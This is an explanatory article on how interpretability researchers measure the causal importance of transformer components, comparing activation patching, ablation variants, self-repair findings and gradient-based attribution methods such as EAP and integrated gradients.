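# Causal importance of network components: ablatability, patching and gradient attribution

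## What it means to say that part of a network matters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters, which a training procedure tunes on data. Researchers do not write the resulting computation by hand and cannot simply read it off the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reconstruct it. Much of this work is attribution, which means identifying the parts of the network that produce a given behaviour, such as completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A component is any part whose importance is in question, from a whole layer down to a single number.

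Attribution requires a definition of importance and a way to measure it. Researchers have proposed more than one of each, and the definitions can give conflicting answers even on a network small enough to check by hand.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the research is on transformer language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the decoder-only transformer as the standard architecture of GPT, Gemini and Claude, although OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

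A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. One run of this computation is called a forward pass, and it begins by looking up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. For example, the small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) has 768 numbers per vector, four layers, a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and about 67 million parameters.

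The vector at each position is the start of the residual stream. Every layer contains a block of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Each takes the current vector, computes an update and adds it to that vector. The final vector is therefore the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the components, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. This matters for attribution because changing one component's output alters the input of the components after it. A component therefore affects the network's output both directly and indirectly through later components, and these effects can reinforce or cancel each other.

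An attention head moves information from one position to another. It multiplies the residual stream by weight matrices (a weight matrix is a table of parameters that turns one vector into another) to obtain a query, a key and a value for each position. To update a given position, the head compares that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, by a dot product, and scales the results. This yields one score *s* per position. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

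weight of position *j* = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

The head averages the values with these weights, and one more matrix maps the average back into the residual stream. Because softmax uses exponentials, a position with a modestly higher score receives most of the weight. Two positions with scores of 2 and 0 receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12. With scores of 10 and 0, the leading position receives over 0.9999, and softmax is saturated, meaning that changing the leading score by one point barely changes the weights.

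The MLP processes each position separately. A first weight matrix turns the residual stream vector into a longer list of numbers (3,072 in the small model above). The MLP then applies a nonlinear function to each number, such as the ReLU, max(0, *x*), or a smoother variant. Each result is the activation of one neuron. A second matrix holds an output vector for each neuron, and the MLP multiplies each vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results.

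After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into output probabilities.

Heads and neurons, the obvious units, do not always correspond to a single intelligible computation. One can instead write a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, each the outer product of two vectors. A subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with one vector and outputs the other vector scaled by the result. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 matrices inside their model's layers into 38,912 subcomponents, of which roughly 10,000 ended up in use.

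### Slopes and first-order estimates

The gradient of an output with respect to a number inside the network is a slope. It measures how much the output changes, per unit, when that number changes by a very small amount. The gradient for a vector has one slope per entry. A backward pass, which works back from the output to the input, gives the slopes for all the intermediate values at once, so gradients take little compute.

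A slope also yields a guess about larger changes. The first-order estimate multiplies the slope by the size of the change:

change in output ≈ slope × change in component

The function *y* = *x*² has a slope of 6 at *x* = 3, and multiplying that slope by a change in *x* gives an estimate of the change in *y*. If *x* rises by 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 and the true change is 0.61. If *x* falls to 0, the estimate is −18 and the true change is −9. The estimate is exact when the function is a straight line between the two points. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how much the slope varies between them, which can't be determined from the slope at the starting point.

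### Measuring a change in the output

A transformer's output is a list of tens of thousands of probabilities, so "how much the output changed" needs a definition too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference for most purposes. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", this is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 3 means that "Mary" is about twenty times as probable as "John". The logit difference is roughly additive across components, unlike probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, a component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, and an intervention that damages the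 model can increase the difference by making the wrong answer less likely.

Cross-entropy compares the model's predictions with real text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the text, averaged over many tokens. The small model above has a cross-entropy of 2.71, which corresponds (with natural logarithms) to a typical probability of about one in fifteen for the correct token.

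KL divergence compares two sets of probabilities with each other, usually those of the original model, *p*, and those of the modified model, *q*:

KL(*p*, *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

KL divergence is zero only when the original and modified models' output distributions are identical, so it counts improvements as well as damage. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the modified model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. This makes KL divergence suitable for testing a claim that nothing has changed, but less convenient for studying one narrow behaviour, because it also registers much unrelated variation. A component may matter on one measure and not on another, so a statement about importance is incomplete unless it names the measure.

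### Three questions behind one word

Even when the measure is fixed, calling a component important may answer any of three questions. How much does the output change when the component changes slightly? How much does it change when the component is replaced with something else, such as zero or its value from another prompt? Can the network produce the output without the component at all?

The answers often agree. Suppose two parts *a* and *b* feed an output *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), and both equal 0.4. Then *y* is 0.8, the slope of *y* with respect to each part is 1, removing either part lowers *y* by 0.4, and neither part is dispensable. The answers no longer agree when *a* = *b* = 1.

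| Change | *a* | *b* | *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reduce *a* slightly | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *a* | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove *b* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a network with one ReLU neuron computes *h* = max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*) and outputs *y* = 1 − *h*. When *a* and *b* are both 1, *y* is 1 and its slope with respect to each of them is zero. Removing either one, by setting it to 0, leaves *y* unchanged, but removing both takes *y* to 0, so the output does depend on them. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a tiny network of this kind to show that saturation can cause both gradients and one-at-a-time removal to miss parts that matter.

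When *a* = *b* = 1, the gradient correctly predicts that removing *a* will have no effect. When *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the slope for *a* is again zero, but removing *a* takes *y* from 1 to 0, so the first-order estimate misses the whole effect. A better estimate of the effect of removal would correct this error, but it would still be zero when *a* = *b* = 1.

Philosophers of causation call the case of *a* = *b* = 1 overdetermination. For example, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that neural networks are prone to overdetermination because a layer has many neurons acting at once, and two of them may push a later neuron onto the flat part of its response curve. He also concedes that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model,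 and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each can still be detected.

Researchers have documented backup behaviour in real networks. In the task with John and Mary, ablating an important "name mover" head causes another head to do the same job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation then makes the original component look less important than it is, though the remaining effect is usually large enough to detect. The toy example is an extreme version of this behaviour, and it does not show how often backup hides a real component's effect completely.

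Two components' contributions can also cancel, so that removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not. A claim about what a network does without a component is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what else was removed.

### Why the answer matters

Claims about circuits depend most directly on how importance is measured. A circuit is a subset of components and connections claimed to account for a behaviour, so a component that a method wrongly scores as zero will be missing from the circuit.

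Model editing and unlearning (making a model lose particular information) use importance scores to choose which parts of a network to change. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) lists several such methods, including DEPN, which edits the neurons responsible for privacy leaks, and WAGLE, which selects the most influential weights for unlearning. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating selected attention heads can remove a chosen capability.

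Importance scores are evidence about what a behaviour depends on, but they are a poor guide to where an edit will work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They located the relevant layers for each fact by causal tracing, which corrupts the prompt with noise and restores internal values to see where the right answer returns. They then edited the fact at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a more controlled test, with synthetic facts planted at known places in a model. The locating method was right in 17 of 18 blind pairs, but the place of storage matched the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 unlearning targets. Mueller suggests that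 missed redundant causes may explain part of the mismatch, but this is still a conjecture.

Safety arguments rest on the same evidence. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, hope that understanding internal mechanisms will help people predict and design the behaviour of networks "for the purposes of safety and control". Such predictions rely on claims about which components don't matter as much as on claims about which do. An analyst might declare a component irrelevant because removing it made no difference in one test. If that component takes over another's function whenever the other is inactive, the prediction will fail on the inputs where this happens.

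### Three positions and two disagreements

The literature considered here mostly uses three approaches to importance. Activation patching defines a component's importance as the effect of replacing its activation with its value on another prompt. Attribution patching keeps that definition but uses gradients to estimate the effect for all components at once. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, examine its errors and propose a repaired version, AtP*. Ablatability, the basis of the methods SPD and VPD, counts a component as unimportant only if the output is preserved when the component is removed to any degree and in any combination with other unimportant components. By this definition, *a* and *b* in the example cannot both be unimportant.

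One disagreement is about numerical accuracy. Activation patching measures the effect of replacing a component's activation, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effect. The questions are how large the estimate's error is, for which components, and how much more computation a better estimate takes. Experiments can settle these questions, because one can always make the replacement and compare the measured effect with the estimate.

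The conceptual disagreement is about whether the effect of a single replacement is the right test of importance, even when that effect is measured exactly. This is easy to confuse with the question of how accurately a method estimates the effect. The 2025 paper on SPD objects that gradient attributions are often poor approximations of "ground-truth causal importance", but the strength of that objection depends on what counts as the ground truth. Kramár and colleagues use the effect of replacement, whereas the SPD paper uses ablatability. By the SPD paper's standard, even a perfect estimate of the replacement effect can give the wrong answer.

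## Importance as the effect of replacing one component

In activation patching, a researcher overwrites one component's activation, lets the rest of the network run and records how the output changes. Its main advantage as a definition of importance is that it involves no approximation, because the network runs with the component changed and every later component reacts to the change. The result is in the units of the behaviour, such as logits, and its sign shows whether the component was helping or hurting. A gradient, by contrast, describes only very small changes, and a correlation between an activation and a behaviour doesn't establish that the network uses the activation.

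Neural networks also suit this kind of experiment better than the systems most other sciences study. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers know a network's causal structure with certainty, can intervene on it as often as they like and can read every variable at once.

### The definition and a worked example

Kramár and colleagues begin with pairs of prompts. The behaviour occurs on the clean prompt, and a matched reference prompt supplies the replacement activations. With *L* as the metric, the effect of a component *n* is:

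*I*(*n*) = average over prompt pairs of [ *L*(clean prompt, with *n* set to its reference-prompt value) − *L*(clean prompt) ]

Kramár and colleagues define the importance of *n* as the absolute value *c*(*n*) = |*I*(*n*)|, because they care more about the size of the effect than its direction. They take the absolute value after averaging, so a head whose effect is +2 logits on half of the pairs and −2 on the other half has an importance of zero.

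*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, describes the procedure using two prompts and three forward passes. In this example, the clean prompt is "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The reference prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The numbers below are invented.

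| Run | Source of the head's output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | Clean prompt | 3 |
| Reference prompt | Reference prompt | −3 |
| Clean prompt, head overwritten | Reference prompt | 1 |

The effect of the head on this pair is 1 − 3 = −2, so its normal output was raising the difference in favor of the correct answer. If overwriting another head raised the difference to 4, that head's effect would be +1, meaning its normal output was lowering the difference. Researchers often divide the effect by the gap between the two unmodified runs. The gap here is 6, so the first head accounts for a third of it.

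A head that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero, so this is a narrow measure of importance. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find the components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that register that the answer should be a country.

The choice of reference prompt can therefore decide which components a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested this on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Earlier researchers had worked out the model's circuit for the name task by hand, and it has three main "name mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across heads. When they changed only the second "John",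 as above, they missed most of the name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method.

### What to put in the component's place

Some researchers replace a component's activation without using a reference prompt. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on a randomly chosen input. These methods work for any behaviour, even when nobody can write a matched prompt.

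Replacing an activation with zero or its mean can put the network into a state that no input would produce. Zero has no special meaning for most activations, and the mean can be just as artificial. Mueller repeats an example in which the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a point they never occupy. If the output changes after such a replacement, the cause may be the unusual new value rather than the loss of the original.

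Zhang and Nanda found signs of this problem in causal tracing, the noise-based method that Hase and colleagues used. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the key tokens gave a clear peak of importance in the MLP layers around layer 16. Replacing those tokens with the name of a similar landmark or person gave a peak only one-fifth to one-half as high.

The name task offered a partial explanation. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with their roles reversed, but with noise the name movers gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean activations of the heads that steer the name movers. This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. They call the evidence tentative and don't claim that results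 obtained with noise are illusory. They recommend matched prompts where these exist, as do Heimersheim and Nanda.

### Noising, denoising and the metric

Patching can run in either direction. In noising, defined above, the researcher puts a reference activation into the clean run and looks for damage, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher puts a clean activation into the reference run and looks for recovery, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on A and B.

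| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C requires both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Has no effect |
| C requires either A or B | Has no effect | Restores the behaviour |

The example *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1 belongs in the second row. Setting *a* to 0 (noising) leaves *y* at 1, but restoring *a* to 1 when both inputs are 0 (denoising) brings *y* back to 1. Denoising can therefore reveal some redundant components that noising misses.

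Denoising can also miss important components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, because the neuron's clean value already incorporates the clean outputs of everything before it. Restoring only the head has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who only denoised would conclude that the neuron was the whole circuit.

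The choice of metric can hide components too. GPT-2 small has two "negative" heads, which make the correct name less likely. In Zhang and Nanda's denoising experiments, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03 on the reference prompt, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the negative heads scored −0.022 and was missed when the metric was probability, but was detected when it was logit difference.

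The metric can be an internal activation instead of the model's final output. A circuit search had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit included a fourth-layer feature that promotes the next item in a series, but nothing that explained where this feature came from. Mueller re-ran the search with the feature's activation as the metric and found a chain leading up to it, from detectors of single numbers to detectors of increasing sequences. These earlier components affected the feature, but their effect on the final output was too small for them to enter the first circuit.

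### Optimal ablation

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) try to settle the choice of replacement by defining a component's importance as the gap between the full model's performance and the best performance the model could have achieved without that component. "Without" means that the replacement value carries no information about the input.

They distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by false information in its place. If a head normally passes on "Mary" and the researcher replaces its output with the value for "Alice", later layers lose the right name and also receive a wrong one. Li and Janson want to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, so they replace component *A* with the constant that does the least harm:

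*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average loss between the model with *A* set to *a* and the original model

The average covers all the inputs for the task, and the same constant is used for every input. In practice, Li and Janson start the constant at the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

Their main theoretical result is that replacing a component's output with the best constant gives a loss at least as low as any other replacement that ignores the input. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants. The average loss over random draws is a weighted average of the losses for the individual constants, so it can't be lower than the loss for the best one. Any extra loss from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

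The extra damage is large. Li and Janson measured the effect of ablating attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the name task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss measured by the standard methods therefore came from the replacement value. The ranking of components under optimal ablation also had a rank correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from matched prompts, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. This supports the advice to use matched prompts where possible.

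Optimal ablation lacks some advantages of patching. It measures distance from the original model's output, so it doesn't separate helpful components from harmful ones. It also depends on variation across inputs. A component with the same output on every input would score zero even if the model would fail without it, because the best constant to replace it with is that same output.

### The cost of testing every component

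Patching a component takes one forward pass for each prompt pair, so testing every one is manageable for attention heads but not for neurons in a large model. Kramár and colleagues count each neuron separately at every token position because its activation varies by position. Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, has 2.7 billion such components on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a thousand forward passes per second, testing them all would take about a month for a single prompt pair, and importance is defined as an average over many pairs.

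Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching coarse units first, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to finer ones only where the coarse patches have an effect. Another way to save computation is to estimate all the effects at once with gradients and patch only the highest-scoring components. Neither approach changes what the researcher is trying to measure.

### Redundancy and self-repair

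The main objection to single replacements is that they can give both of two redundant components an importance of zero, as the example with *a* = *b* = 1 showed. This happens even when the effects are measured exactly, so more computation would not fix it. Optimal ablation doesn't help either, since removing one of the pair doesn't worsen the model's performance while the other is in place.

Mueller distinguishes overdetermination, in which two causes act at once, from preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before the other can. An example of preemption is a rock that breaks a bottle just before a second rock would have. Backup heads are also a case of preemption. They do little until the main head fails, so testing one component at a time can't find them.

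McGrath and colleagues measured how strongly a network compensates for the ablation of a layer. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when nothing else changes. They also measured the total effect, which is the change in that logit after resample ablation of the layer, with later layers free to change. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation might also disrupt later layers.

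Two responses explained the difference. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. At layer 23 of 32, where the relationship was strongest, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network.

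Earlier researchers had suspected that backup behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, the network might barely compensate on one token and overcompensate on the next, in which case ablating a helpful head improved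 the prediction.

Some of this repair is a side effect of LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer's final step. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains, including other components' contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation disturbs the size of the residual stream most, which is another reason to avoid it.

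Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel earlier outputs. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Here the patching result seems right, because 0.3*x* is the head's net contribution. If instead a backup head makes up 70% of the loss, 0.3*x* correctly measures what the network loses when only the first head is ablated, but it poorly describes which head was producing the effect before the ablation.

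How much this harms circuit discovery depends on how complete the repair is. Rushing and Nanda argue that the harm is usually limited, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest and still rank near the top after losing a good part of their measured effect. They concede that repair may be complete on some narrow sets of prompts, and that it can move borderline components above or below the threshold. However, McGrath and colleagues say that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Mueller also objects to treating the missed components as a small loss, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, researchers will systematically overlook those kinds.

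### Replacing several components at once

Defenders of patching can reply that it can be applied to several components at once. The definition used by Kramár and colleagues extends directly to sets, where one overwrites every member with its reference value and measures the change. In the example with *a* = *b* = 1, replacing both changes *y* from 1 to 0, which reveals the redundancy.

In real models, the joint effect of replacing several components can differ substantially from the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time.

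Choosing which sets of components to test is difficult, because the 2.7 billion components in the Chinchilla example form more than 3 × 10¹⁸ pairs alone. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. For backup heads, a researcher can ablate the components already found and test the rest again. This doesn't work for overdetermination, because neither component in the pair stands out when tested individually. Mueller therefore also recommends activating components on inputs where they are normally inactive, which extends the logic of denoising to cases without a matched prompt.

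Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, avoid choosing sets by sampling them. Their method, COAR, ablates a random fraction of all the components, records the output and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a linear regression:

predicted output = *b* + sum of *w*ᵢ over the components left in place

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of component *i*. It estimates the component's average contribution when various other components are missing, whereas patching measures its contribution with everything else intact.

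Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on image classifiers, and they ablated parameters rather than activations. In one experiment, the components were the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50. They zeroed a random 5% of the filters 100,000 times, fitted scores for each image, and used the scores to predict the effects of new random ablations of the same size. These predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the true effects. Adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone gave a correlation of 0.34, so single ablations only weakly predicted the effect of ablating over a thousand filters together. COAR used about four times as many forward passes as the single ablations, but it also beat the alternatives when fitted on a half to a fifth as many samples.

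The scores were also useful for editing the network. Zeroing eight filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy intact. Shah and colleagues report that the scores were predictive for the language models GPT-2 and Phi-2 as well.

COAR does give redundant components some credit, but the amount depends on how much the researcher removes. In the earlier example, *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*) with *a* = *b* = 1. If the researcher removes each part independently half of the time, *y* averages 1 when *a* stays and 0.5 when it is removed, so *a* scores 0.5, as does *b*. But the fitted line predicts 1.25 with both parts present, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, while the true values are 1, 1 and 0. If the researcher removes each part only 5% of the time, both are rarely removed together and each score falls to 0.05. With three interchangeable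 parts removed at the same rate, each score falls to 0.0025, which would be hard to distinguish from zero in a regression on noisy data.

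## Gradient attribution as a cheap estimate of that effect

Attribution patching (AtP) uses two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair to estimate the effect of patching each of a network's components. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, and it began as a project at Anthropic with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Kramár and colleagues also credit papers from 2016 and 2017 with the same kind of approximation.

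### From a replacement to a slope

Let *f*(*v*) be the metric on the clean prompt when component *n* has the value *v* and the rest of the network runs as usual. If *c* is the component's clean activation and *r* its reference activation, the patching effect is *f*(*r*) − *f*(*c*). A Taylor expansion around *c* gives:

*f*(*r*) = *f*(*c*) + (*r* − *c*) · ∇*f*(*c*) + terms in higher powers of (*r* − *c*)

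Dropping the higher terms and subtracting *f*(*c*) leaves the attribution patching formula:

estimated effect of *n* = (reference activation − clean activation) · (gradient of *L* with respect to *n*, at the clean activation)

The dot denotes a dot product, because most activations are vectors. Suppose a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the reference prompt, and the gradient of the logit difference is (1, 0.5). The change is (−2, 1), so the estimate is −2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5 logits.

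One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations of every component, and a backward pass through the clean run gives the gradients. All the gradients come from the same unmodified run, so no component needs its own run. Actual patching needs a separate run for each component because each replacement changes the network differently. The backward pass also follows every path from a component to the output, so the estimate includes indirect effects through later components, though it treats those components as linear.

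Nanda compares the compute that the two methods need on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as much as four, or 30,000 times less. He concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, since a researcher could avoid many passes by patching coarse units first.

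Linearity also makes the scores easy to combine. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. This works only within a layer. The score of a head in layer 7 already includes its influence through layer 8, so adding the score of a layer 8 head would count some of that influence twice.

Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over many prompt pairs, whereas their definition of importance averages the effects first and then takes the absolute value. They take absolute values first so that a component's positive and negative estimates don't cancel out. The head with effects of +2 and −2, which had an importance of zero, would score 2 if the estimates were accurate.

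The approximation should be most accurate when the replacement is a small change. In Nanda's tests on the name task in GPT-2 small, it agreed well with real patching for the outputs of heads and most layers, and for queries, keys and values. It agreed poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

### Scoring connections

Attribution patching can also score a circuit's edges, each of which connects a component *u* to a later component *v*. Patching an edge changes what *v* receives from *u*, while every other component still receives *u*'s clean output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLPs, so patching them one at a time is slow even in a small model.

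Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied Nanda's approximation to edges. In edge attribution patching (EAP), the score is:

score of edge *u* → *v* = (reference output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (gradient of *L* with respect to the input of *v*)

The input of *v* is a sum of earlier components' outputs, so a small change to it has the same effect whichever component it comes from. All edges into *v* therefore share one gradient, which an ordinary backward pass already computes. The researcher ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top *k* as the circuit.

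Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC (automated circuit discovery), an earlier method that Conmy also co-authored. ACDC patches each edge in turn and removes it if the metric changes by less than a chosen threshold. They used three tasks for which researchers had already found circuits by hand: the name task, one in which GPT-2 small completes a year so that it falls after a given year, and one in which a smaller model completes Python documentation.

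For each method, Syed and colleagues varied the threshold and plotted the share of the circuit's edges the method found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and 0.5 for guessing. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks and on average, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. On the name task, only six edges outside the known circuit had EAP scores beyond ±0.25.

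EAP only approximates patching, so it is surprising that it beats a method that uses real patching. Syed and colleagues found that its estimates were not very accurate, explaining only 27% of the variance in the measured effects on the documentation task. Matching a circuit that people found by hand is a different test from matching the results of patching, and the hand-found circuits may contain mistakes.

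ACDC may also have been a weak baseline. Syed and colleagues describe it as better than earlier methods, but *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of seminar notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), gives it an average area of 0.596 across the tasks in its original evaluation, compared with 0.692 for subnetwork probing. Subnetwork probing is an older method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep.

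The notes also describe a test that favours ACDC. Its developers shuffled a network's attention matrices, which should have left it unable to do the task, then searched for circuits anyway. Subnetwork probing and an older first-order score for attention heads both seemed to find circuits that did the task well, but ACDC did not. Gradient scores can therefore produce convincing false positives. This supports Syed and colleagues' recommendation to run EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, a combination that did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

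### Averaging the slope along a path

The slope at the clean activation can be very different from the slope elsewhere on the way to the reference activation. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the slope along the straight line between two points. For a function *F*, an input *x* and a baseline *x′*, the attribution to the *i*th entry of the input is:

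IG*ᵢ* = (*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [slope of *F* with respect to *x*ᵢ, at *x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)] dα

When *y* = min(1, *a* + *b*), *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, the first-order estimate misses the whole effect of removing *a*, as shown earlier. Along the path from *a* = 0 to *a* = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of −2 gives the correct effect, −1. In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over a few points. With five points (*a* = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the average slope is 0.4 and the estimate is −0.8.

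Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline. Patching one component at a time lacks this property. When *a* = *b* = 1, the two patching effects add up to 0, even though replacing both parts lowers *y* by 1. Integrated gradients move both parts together from 0 to 1. The slope of *y* with respect to each part is 1 until both reach 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each part receives an attribution of 0.5, and the total is 1.

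Researchers disagree about whether completeness is worth having. Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* defends using integrated gradients between a network's layers. It lists completeness as one of five reasonable requirements and argues that only integrated gradients meet all five. A sceptic replied that no sensible method can guarantee completeness and that attribution does not need it. A defender answered that without some such limit the attributions would not be properly normalised. Whether integrated gradients are the only method that qualifies also depends heavily on the exact requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers several other sets of requirements that do single out the method.

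The result also depends on the baseline. If *y* = min(1, *a*) and *a* = 2, the attribution to *a* is 1 with a baseline of 0, but 0 with a baseline of 1. For images, the usual baseline is a black image. Inside a network, neither zero nor the average activation is obviously correct, and Apollo Research acknowledge that they have no principled way to choose. In circuit discovery, the reference prompt can supply the baseline. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the scores then depend on that prompt, as patching results do.

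Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in *m* steps, from the reference prompt to the clean one. It runs the model on each blend, takes the gradient at the input of *v* and averages the results:

score of edge *u* → *v* = (reference output of *u* − clean output of *u*) · (average gradient with respect to the input of *v* over the *m* blends)

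Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, whereas plain EAP doesn't, because the divergence between the clean run and itself is at its minimum of zero. Every gradient there is therefore zero, and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

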